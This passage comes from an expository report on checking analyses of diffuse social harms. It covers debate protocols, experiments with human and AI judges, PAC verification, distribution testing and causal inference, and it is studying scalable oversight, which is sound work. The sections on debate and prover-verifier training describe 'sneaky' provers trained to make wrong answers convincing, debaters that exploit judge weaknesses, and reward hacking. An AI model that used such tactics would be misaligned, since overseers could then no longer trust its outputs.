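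The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong without revealing the factors. But Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten more. Bob loses because he can't show where the flaw in her argument is.

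Something similar could happen with a long report on social harm. Suppose a company publishes a 600-page analysis concluding that its app has no effect on loneliness, but a good experiment shows that it does. The company's analysts made hundreds of decisions about which records to drop and how to fill gaps in the data, and each looks reasonable. A critic could have strong reasons to reject the conclusion but be unable to identify the decision that produced it.

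*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim the same way, and they continue until they reach one that a human can judge. In each round, Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she got it wrong. Nobody knows the true answer before the last round, so Bob's error is measured by comparing his probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply.

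Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits each part into ten smaller ones, his error shrinks to one point, and if she does so again, it shrinks to a tenth of a point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

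This protects the judge from a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice can be sure of winning only under two conditions. First, an AI system like her must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Second, her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only modest doubt about the whole. Formally, if each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

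Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. Critical flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to eliminate the majority, which gives ρ = 4. By the same calculation, if only 51% of studies found that companion apps make people lonelier, overturning 1 in 51 of those would eliminate the majority, giving ρ = 51. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has ρ = 10.

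These differences matter because the number of debates needed to train the AI systems grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, this is about 1,000 for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10. Bob's workload also rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can't present hundreds at once. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in their main theorem, caused by their original definition of stability.

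The main difficulty with a causal assumption comes in the last round of the debate, where the theorem treats the human judge's answer as the truth. If no human can tell whether the two groups would have changed equally without the companion app, the judge's answer will be a guess. Stability is less of a problem. If the companion-app result depends on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the result is stable, because it has about a 5% chance of failing for that reason.

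The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It means that training will reward AI systems for answering correctly most of the time, though the judge could still be wrong in any particular debate. An AI company could use such a guarantee in training, but it would not reassure a ministry deciding on one product.

### How well people judge debates

Two recent experiments tested debate on factual claims that people disagree about or know little about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. They gave a first answer, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser for three rounds, and answered again. The adviser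 argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

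| Experiment | Help for the judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The adviser was worst for judges who had started with the right answer, about half of whom switched to the wrong one when it argued against them. An agency that receives one AI-written analysis of a diffuse harm from a company is in a similar position to a judge with a single adviser.

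But judges who had watched a debate were still wrong 30% of the time about COVID-19 and 42% of the time about science and technology. The science debate group had also started below 50% accuracy, which left it more room to improve. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that judgments made after a debate with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to experts, but the experts would then have most of the work.

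Debaters can also win over judges for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average change of style would probably have less effect. However, training an AI system to win debates would favour the changes that work.

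All three experiments needed an answer key, and the experts who write such keys make mistakes. In *NewsBench* (2026), AI judges and human experts checked factual claims in news reports. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, the experts accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. If experts miss errors like this in a single sentence, an answer key for claims about the causes of loneliness would be much less reliable.

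### How well AI systems judge debates

An agency with thousands of analyses to check might want to use a cheaper, weaker AI system as the judge. Results for such judges are mixed. In Carro's experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and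 the judge checked less for itself when it had a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

The weakest judges may do better when AI systems cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreements step by step and then presented the result to a judge. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered that of stronger judges. A judge who sees only the agreed result has little protection if both systems make the same mistake.

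If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check the claim by working through that input. The judge has no similar way to test an objection to the companion-app study's causal assumption.

### Training AI systems to be easy to check

Developers can also train AI systems to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems while a small model, the verifier, predicted whether each solution was correct. The large model earned rewards as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

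During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the model was not trained on their reactions. But they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. Training that teaches a model to explain correct answers clearly can also teach it to make wrong answers look convincing.

Debate can also be used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained through debate were less likely than models trained only on an AI judge's marks to earn high marks without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues describe another experiment in which debate training made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

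Kirchner and colleagues could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones because mathematics problems have known answers. To train a model the same way to write clear analyses of companion apps, a developer would need many past analyses and would need to know which of their verdicts were right.

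## How much data must a checker collect independently?

In the interactive proofs and debates described so far, a judge could settle some disputes by looking something up in a text that both sides had, such as a line in a questionnaire or the value of a formula at one point. An analysis of a diffuse harm makes a claim about a population, such as the companion app's 10 million users. The regulator can't look up whether that claim is true and has to draw a sample of people and measure them, so a checker with plenty of time and computing power can still have too little data.

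### A list and a population

Suppose the company gives the regulator a list showing whether each of its 10 million users cancelled within a year. The regulator can read the whole list, calculate whatever it wants from it, and look up the true answer for any user it chooses. If at least 5% of the entries are false, looking up 60 users at random gives the regulator about a 95% chance of finding a false entry. Sixty lookups would give about the same chance for a list of 10 billion.

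*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) explains that this method works for any claim about a fixed list but not for claims about a probability distribution. Suppose the company publishes a table showing how its lonely users divide into 10,000 types, defined by age, region and hours of use. The regulator can interview lonely users at random, but meeting one person of a given type neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that 0.01% of lonely users are of that type.

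Chiesa and Gur proved that a verifier with a full description of a distribution over n types can check any property of it with about √n samples. They also proved that for some properties no description lowers this number. For 10,000 types, the verifier needs about 100 samples, multiplied by a factor that grows with the precision required.

### Checking that no better rule exists

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether a verifier can check what someone has learned from data while using much less data than the learner did. They called their framework PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning.

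In this framework, an analyst picks a rule from a class of candidates to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user is lonely. The rule's error is the share of the population it gets wrong. The analyst claims that this error is at most t above the lowest error of any rule in the class. As in any interactive proof, the verifier should nearly always accept an honest analyst's rule and almost never accept one whose error exceeds that limit.

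The verifier can measure the error of one given rule to within about t by testing it on about 1/t² random people, however many other rules the class contains. But if the error is 15%, the rule could be the best available or a poor one, and testing it further won't show which.

The analyst can sometimes settle this with a certificate. Consider rules of the form "people who use the app for more than x hours a day are lonely, and the rest are not". The analyst claims that no choice of x gives an error below 15%, and points to two groups:

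- lonely people who use the app for less than one hour a day, who make up 15% of the population
- people who are not lonely and use it for more than two hours a day, who make up another 15%

A rule can classify anyone in the first group correctly only if x is below one hour, but then it misclassifies everyone in the second group. Every rule therefore misclassifies at least one whole group. The verifier only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups, which takes a modest sample, and doesn't have to test any alternative rules.

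Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules that combine d thresholds. Finding a good rule takes about d samples, while checking one takes about √d if the verifier accepts an error of up to roughly twice the lowest possible. For d = 10,000, finding a rule takes data from about 10,000 people and checking it takes data from about 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. They also constructed a class of rules for which checking takes about as many samples as learning, so the reduction depends on the problem.

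Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that a verifier needs at least about √d/t² samples in total. Here d is now the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is by the largest number of cases the rules can sort into yes and no in every possible way. Learning takes about d/t² samples, so verifying can reduce the total by a factor of at most about √d.

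A regulator can get a list of users cheaply, but has to pay for an interview to learn whether a user is lonely. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples, such as these interviews, for any class of rules if the honest analyst has unlimited computing power. When the analyst's computing power is limited, the savings are smaller and harder to obtain.

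One practical method from Goldwasser and colleagues is to hide known answers among unknown ones. The regulator finds out for itself whether each of 148 users cancelled, mixes their names into a list of several thousand, and asks the company for everyone's answer. The company doesn't know which 148 the regulator can check. If it falsifies 2.5% of the answers, there is only about a 2.4% chance that none of the 148 is among them. If all 148 match, the regulator can use the whole list, confident that few of the answers are false. This works for facts the company can look up, so it would not work for loneliness unless the company had measured it.

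PAC verification, unlike a reproduction, compares the result with a new sample of the population. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier can therefore reject a result based on skewed data, even if the company did every calculation correctly.

### Published certificates

An interactive proof requires the analyst to be available for questions, and a company may not want to answer every regulator separately. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) designed certificates that an analyst publishes once and anyone can check later.

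They consider analyses made up of statistical queries. Each query is a question about the share of a population that has some feature, such as "What share of users under 25 feel lonely?", and the answer must be correct to within a tolerance t. The queries are adaptive, meaning the analyst can use earlier answers to choose the next query. For example, after finding that young users are lonelier, the analyst might ask about young users who live alone.

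Adaptive questions require more data because the analyst may choose them based on chance patterns in the sample. In a sample of 1,000 users, young people who live alone might look unusually lonely by chance. If the analyst then asks ten more questions about them using the same sample, that chance pattern can distort all ten answers. The analyst can avoid this by collecting new data for every question or by using methods that limit how much the answers reveal about the sample. With the best known methods, answering k adaptive questions to within an error of t takes about √k/t² samples.

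The verifier has an easier task. It receives all the questions before it draws its own sample, so accidents in that sample cannot have influenced them. It can then answer the whole batch from about log(k)/t² samples. For a tolerance of one percentage point (t = 0.01), and ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers are:

| Adaptive queries (k) | Analyst's samples | Verifier's samples |
|---|---|---|
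| 100 | 100,000 | 46,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 92,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 138,000 |

At k = 10,000, √k is 100 and the natural logarithm of k is about 9.2, so the verifier needs about an eleventh of the analyst's data. The saving is small for short analyses and grows with the number of questions.

The certificate is a list of the queries and their answers. The verifier checks it in two steps:

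1. It runs the analyst's algorithm again, but takes each answer from the certificate. If the algorithm asks a question that is not on the list, or reaches a different conclusion, the verifier rejects.
2. It answers all the queries from its own sample. If any of its answers differs from the certificate's by more than two-thirds of t, it rejects.

The second step works because the verifier's own answers are within t/3 of the truth. Any answer that passes must then be within t of the truth, which is accurate enough for the algorithm to reach a valid conclusion.

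The checker can sample a different population from the one the producer used. A company could produce a certificate from American users, and a Swedish agency could check it against a sample of Swedes. If the certificate passes, the conclusion is valid for Sweden too. If it fails, the agency knows not to rely on the result in Sweden, though the company may have been honest.

Ngo and Kim state that the verifier has to simulate the whole algorithm, so it saves data but not computation. An agency that lacked the computing resources to run the original analysis couldn't check it this way either.

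The other limit is that, for some classes of prediction rules, any verification of this kind requires an exponential number of queries. Mutreja and Shafer proved that a verifier for these classes needs at least about √d/t² samples. If it could check a rule with only a few queries, it could answer them from fewer samples than that, so the logarithm of the number of queries must be at least about √d. For d = 10,000, this gives something like 2¹⁰⁰ queries, or about a 1 followed by 30 zeros, if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1. No computer could work through that many, even if the agency had all the data it needed.

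The verifier also needs an algorithm to rerun, which is a further difficulty for research on social harm. The algorithm can be a program that follows fixed rules, and Ngo and Kim extend their method to some programs that use random numbers. But if the companion-app team chose its comparison group through an informal discussion, the verifier cannot rerun that choice. An agency could still check every percentage in the team's report against a new sample, but it could not use the certificate to confirm that the team used an agreed method to get from those percentages to its conclusion.

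### Showing a pattern and showing that there is none

A distribution is uniform if every outcome is equally likely. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, found that a verifier with a prover's help can confirm that a distribution is far from uniform by drawing a constant number of samples, however many outcomes there are. Confirming that it is uniform takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of outcomes, even with help.

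Imagine a country with 10,000 districts of equal population. A researcher claims that lonely people are concentrated in certain places, with 75% of them in half the districts. An agency can test her with a guessing game much like the cola test:

1. The agency tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the agency finds a random lonely person and notes the district. If it lands tails, the agency just picks a district at random.
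2. It tells the researcher the district but not how the coin landed.
3. She guesses heads if the district is one of those where she says lonely people are concentrated, and tails otherwise.

If she is right about the concentration, she will guess correctly 75% of the time after heads and 50% of the time after tails, or 62.5% overall. If lonely people are spread evenly, she can't learn anything about the coin from the district, and she will be right half the time whatever she does. About 100 rounds are usually enough to tell 62.5% from 50%, even if there are a million districts. The agency needs to find a lonely person in only about half of those rounds.

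But the number of samples, though constant, does depend on how strong the pattern is, and it can be large when the pattern is faint. Canonne and colleagues show that the prover's chance of guessing correctly exceeds 50% by half the distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes, here 75% minus 50%. If the same half of the districts contained only 52.5% of lonely people, the researcher would guess correctly 51.25% of the time, and the agency would need about 10,000 rounds.

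Suppose a company claims that lonely people are spread evenly across the 10,000 districts. The guessing game can't establish this, because a company that wants to show there is no pattern can guess badly on purpose. Chiesa and Gur proved that a written proof wouldn't reduce the number of samples the agency needs either. There is only one uniform distribution over the districts, so an honest company would always send the same proof, and the agency could write it without the company. Canonne and colleagues point out that the argument also covers conversations, including those with several provers.

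The square root comes from repeats, meaning people who live in the same district as someone already in the sample. If the agency finds 20 lonely people, they will probably live in 20 different districts, whether lonely people live in all 10,000 districts or only 5,000 of them. The two cases start to look different once the sample is large enough to include several repeats, which takes hundreds of people when there are 10,000 districts.

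The theorem suggests by analogy, but doesn't prove, that certifying that a harm exists could take less data than certifying that none does. It isn't a proof because a uniform distribution is not the same as an absence of harm. If the companion app had made every user lonelier by the same amount, the harm would be real but evenly distributed.

Some claims of absence are also easy to check. Chiesa and Gur give the example of a distribution in which at most half of the possible outcomes ever occur. Without help, a verifier needs a sample almost as large as the number of possible outcomes to establish this. A prover can help by listing the outcomes that occur, which the verifier doesn't know. If a company lists 5,000 districts and says that no lonely people live anywhere else, the agency can sample 60 lonely people at random and check whether any live outside those districts. If 5% of all lonely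 people do, the agency has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Many other properties fall between these extremes. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala et al., 2026) describes earlier results on estimating how many outcomes occur, how evenly they are spread or how far their distribution is from uniform. With N possible outcomes, a checker working alone needs close to N samples to estimate any of these, while a checker with a prover needs about √N. For a million outcomes, that means roughly a thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

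A verifier who can choose where to sample needs fewer samples still. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, studied verifiers who can request random samples from a chosen part of the population, as a polling company might survey only women over 60 in one city. According to Du and colleagues, the number of samples these verifiers need grows only with a power of the logarithm of N.

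### What small effects cost

All these methods save data when the analyst had to search through many rules, questions or groups. The companion-app team's main result is a single number, the average rise of 0.05 standard deviations, which didn't require such a search. An agency that wants to estimate it equally precisely needs about as many people as the team did.

A standard calculation shows how many that is. Suppose that the agency compares n users with n non-users, and that the true difference is d standard deviations. (This d has nothing to do with the VC dimension.) Chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard error of √(2/n). To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that level in 80% of studies, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.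 Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7/d²

Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations requires 63 people per group, which a small team could interview in a few weeks. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,280 per group, or more than 12,500 people in total, because an effect one-tenth the size needs a sample a hundred times as large. This is a particular problem for diffuse harms, since each person's share of the harm is small by definition.

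An underpowered study can easily make such a harm seem absent. If the true effect is 0.05 standard deviations and a company surveys only 63 users and 63 non-users, it has about a 94% chance of finding no significant difference. The company could report this result honestly, and a regulator who checked every calculation would find no errors. But the study's margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.35 standard deviations, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a harm seven times larger than the real one. The regulator would learn more by calculating how large a harm the study could have missed, which takes one line of arithmetic and no new data.

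A checker needs much less data if it knows which people to study. In the companion-app example, the whole effect comes from 2 million users whose loneliness rose by 0.25 standard deviations. If the team tells the agency how to identify these users in advance and how to find similar non-users, the agency needs only about 251 people in each group to detect the effect, instead of 6,280.

A specific claim spares the agency more data collection if the agency would otherwise have to search for the harm. Suppose an app raises loneliness by 0.25 standard deviations in one of 100 separate groups of users and has no effect on the others. If a critic names the right group, the agency needs to survey only about 500 people. Otherwise, it has to test all 100 groups. At the usual 5% level it would expect about five false alarms, so it needs a stricter threshold. It would then have to survey about 600 users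 and 600 non-users in every group, or roughly 120,000 people in total. It would need to survey the same number to check a company's claim that the app harms none of the 100 groups.

The critic may have found the group by searching hundreds of possibilities until one looked bad. This matters little if the agency tests the named group on new people, because a finding that was an accident of the original data will probably not appear again.

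### Samples show only what happened

A verifier with two competing provers may need hardly any data. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a verifier who must decide which of two prediction models is more accurate, with help from two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest. Its motivating example is predicting how proteins interact, where finding the true answer for a single case can take an expensive experiment.

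In the simplest version, the verifier picks a random set of cases and asks both provers for the true answer to each. If they disagree about any case, the verifier does the experiment for that one and then believes whichever prover was right. One experiment is enough if the verifier can choose the case. If it can only collect random cases with known answers, it needs more of them to be more accurate.

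A regulator could use this method when a company and its critics disagree about a fact that can be looked up, such as whether a certain user cancelled. The method wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether the app made that user lonelier, because the regulator would have no record of that to check.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply PAC verification to studies that try to rule out other explanations. In their hypothetical study, people who play the accordion have more cancer. Accordion players may be older, so the researchers take age into account. A verifier could then check that no rule in the class predicts cancer better by giving more weight to age and less to the accordion. An agency could similarly check whether age or income predicts loneliness better than use of the companion app. But the rules can only use what someone has measured, and the best predictor of loneliness may not be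 its cause.

Every result in this section concerns the observed distribution, which is the people, habits and outcomes that a sample can contain. A larger sample would show more precisely how lonely the app's users are and how they differ from non-users. But no sample can include the same users as they would have been without the app, so none of these methods can measure that counterfactual.

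## Can a causal conclusion be checked without redoing the causal analysis?

Suppose an agency surveys 1,000 heavy users of the companion app and 1,000 light users. In the heavy group 300 people are distressed, compared with 200 in the light group. The groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the agency has confirmed every answer. It still doesn't know whether heavy use made anybody distressed.

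### Three worlds that fit the same table

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing potential outcomes, the outcomes that the same person would have under different conditions. Here, Y(1) is whether a person would be distressed if she used the app heavily, and Y(0) is whether she would be distressed if she used it lightly. The effect of heavy use on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She used the app either heavily or lightly, so a survey can record only one of these outcomes, and the other is her counterfactual. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

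To find out how much distress heavy use caused, the agency needs to know how many of the 1,000 heavy users would have been distressed without it. The survey fits many answers, including these:

| Heavy users who are distressed | The same people, without heavy use | Effect of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 100 more distressed people |
| 300 | 300 | No change in the total |
| 300 | 350 | 50 fewer distressed people |

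If the two groups were alike to begin with, the light users show what would have happened to the heavy users had they used the app less, and the harm is real. But perhaps the heavy users turned to the app because they were already unhappy, and 300 of them would have been distressed anyway. Or perhaps they were even worse off before they turned to it, and the app relieved 50 of them.

Call the unknown number p. The difference between the groups then has two parts:

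300 − 200 = (300 − p) + (p − 200)

The first bracket is the effect of heavy use. The second is selection bias, the difference between the groups that would have existed without heavy use. The survey shows only that the two add up to 100, which could be 100 + 0, 0 + 100 or −50 + 150. Without further assumptions, p could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so heavy use could have done anything from causing 300 cases of distress to preventing 700.

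The agency's data file is identical in all three worlds, so any check that uses only this file, such as rerunning the code, will give the same answer in all three. That answer can be right in at most one.

The agency needs an identification assumption to choose between the worlds. The simplest is that p equals 200, meaning that heavy users would have been distressed as often as light users. A more believable assumption might be that this holds among people of the same age and income who were equally distressed a year earlier. The agency would have to judge whether this is true from what it knows about why people use the app heavily.

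Even with the right value of p, we would not know how many people heavy use harmed or helped. If p is 300, heavy use may have affected nobody, or it may have made 50 people distressed and relieved the distress of 50 others.

### Cheap checks that can expose a bad comparison

A checker can often test an identification assumption indirectly, without estimating the effect again. One way is to use a placebo outcome, which the suspected cause could not have affected. For example, the agency might ask both groups about hay fever. If heavy users also report more hay fever, they may just be more inclined to report complaints of any kind, and the comparison of distress becomes suspect.

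In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues used a similar test on the finding that flu vaccines greatly reduce deaths among older people. They studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people. But before the season began, when there was hardly any flu to prevent, their risk was 61% lower. Healthier people were getting the vaccine, so the comparison counted the effect of their better health as an effect of the vaccine. The test showed that this comparison could not establish how well the vaccine worked, though the test did not establish that either.

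Passing a placebo test is weaker evidence than failing one. A breakup, for example, might distress people and lead them to use the app but have no effect on hay fever, so the agency's test would miss it.

The agency can also compare **trends before exposure**. Suppose that 22% of the future heavy users were distressed two years before the app's launch and 26% one year before, while the light users stayed at 20% throughout. If the heavy users' trend had continued, 30% of them would be distressed now even without the app. That matches the survey's figure, so the gap between the two groups would no longer suggest that the app caused harm.

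Steady trends before the launch would make the comparison more believable. But they can't rule out that many people took up the app just after a breakup, a point Bob made in the debate about the companion-app study.

**Sensitivity analysis** deals with causes that nobody measured. The checker calculates how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain the result. A common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

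E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Distress is 1.5 times as common among heavy users as among light users, so the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it was associated with both heavy use and distress, with a risk ratio of 2.37 for each. If one association was weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

For example, suppose that 60% of heavy users and 20% of light users had recently gone through a breakup. Suppose also that 40% of people are distressed after a breakup, compared with 15% of everyone else, regardless of app use. Among 1,000 heavy users, 240 people with a breakup and 60 without would be distressed, or 300 in total. Among 1,000 light users, the numbers would be 80 and 120, or 200 in total. Breakups would then explain the entire difference, and heavy use would have no effect. In this example, breakups are three times as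 common among heavy users and make distress about 2.7 times as likely, so both ratios exceed 2.37.

The calculation takes a minute and needs no new data. The agency can use it to work out how strong the hidden factor must be, but has to ask users about breakups to find out whether such a factor exists.

Diffuse harms tend to have low E-values. If 21% of heavy users and 20% of light users were distressed, the risk ratio would be 1.05 and the E-value only 1.28. Many ordinary differences between people are that large. However, a small effect can be real even when its E-value is low.

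### Why experiments can miss a diffuse harm

An experiment deals with selection bias directly. If a coin toss decides who uses the app heavily, the two groups differ only by chance at the start, so the light users give a fair estimate of how the heavy users would have fared with light use. The result is also simpler to check, because the agency mainly has to confirm that the researchers assigned people at random, that participants did as they were told, and that few of them dropped out.

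The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption often fails for social harms. Suppose half the students on a campus get the companion app and start staying in more. Their loneliness rises by 0.10 standard deviations. Their friends in the other half see less of them, and their loneliness rises by 0.08. Comparing the halves gives an estimated effect of 0.02, although both halves have become lonelier.

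Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole campuses or towns at random. In a French study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the share of young graduates who were offered job-search help across 235 local labour markets. Eight months later, those offered help were more likely to have stable jobs, but part of their gain came at the expense of job seekers who had not been offered it. Comparing only individuals would have made the programme look better than it was. To use the better design, researchers need many towns, not just many people.

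An eight-week trial also can't detect harms that develop slowly, such as a loss of social skills over three years. In a longer trial, more people drop out, and members of the comparison group may install the app.

Other effects appear only when a whole market adjusts. A company could give an AI system to half its teams at random and measure how much faster they worked. That experiment would not show how many junior staff the company would hire, or what would happen to wages, once all its competitors had the same system. Researchers can't run a randomized experiment on the whole US economy because there is no second one to use as a control.

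### The Six Cities re-analysis

Nobody could randomly assign people to breathe dirty air for 15 years, so Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin.

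The US Environmental Protection Agency relied partly on this study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard had promised to keep participants' information confidential, so it did not publish the records. Instead, it asked the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit funded jointly by the agency and the motor-vehicle industry, to arrange an independent re-analysis.

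Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led a team of Canadian and American researchers who had full access to the data. They also re-analysed the American Cancer Society's much larger study of air pollution. The project took about three years, and the institute published the results in July 2000.

The team first audited the data by comparing a random sample of computer records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and by examining the pollution measurements. The data were generally accurate, but a programming error had ended the follow-up too early for some participants, losing about 1% of the total observation time. Correcting the error raised the difference between Steubenville and Portage from 26% to 28%.

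Krewski and his colleagues then estimated the effect again with different statistical models and with information the Harvard researchers had not used, such as more detailed work histories. The association between pollution and death remained. They also discovered that the association was strongest among people with the least education and largely absent among those who had studied beyond high school.

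This settled the accusations critics could make about the records and calculations. Readers no longer had to trust the Harvard team about the quality of its data, and they had less reason to suspect that the result depended on one convenient model.

The reanalysis did not settle which pollutant was responsible. In the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher mortality, and adjusting for it weakened the association with particles. The team also did not establish why education made such a difference. The institute's reviewers cautioned that no single epidemiological study could prove that air pollution caused the deaths.

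The Harvard study assigned everyone in a city the same pollution level, so it compared only six levels of pollution despite having 8,111 participants. Steubenville could have differed from Portage in some harmful way that nobody had measured, and re-analyzing data from the same participants could not add more cities to the comparison.

New data helped more. In 2006, Francine Laden and colleagues reported eight more years of follow-up, during which the air had improved in some of the cities. Death rates fell more where particle pollution fell more. Fixed differences between the cities could not easily explain this pattern, though other things may have changed along with the air.

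### Has AI reduced young people's employment?

A more recent dispute also concerns a harm that people can't detect in their own case. A 23-year-old who gets no reply to a job application can't tell whether the employer is using AI, is cutting costs because of high interest rates, or preferred someone else.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such an effect in payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records covered millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of the work large language models could affect. Between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6–9%.

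A struggling firm might cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists also compared workers within the same firm in the same month. Anything that affected the whole firm equally would then cancel out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* put the relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI at 13% in its original August 2025 version and at 16% in the November revision.

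The latest headline figure comes from a simpler comparison. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

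The words "if it had kept pace" express the counterfactual. The analysis uses young people in jobs less exposed to AI, such as home health aides, to estimate what would have happened to young software developers without AI. The dispute is about whether that comparison is fair.

**Timing and ageing**

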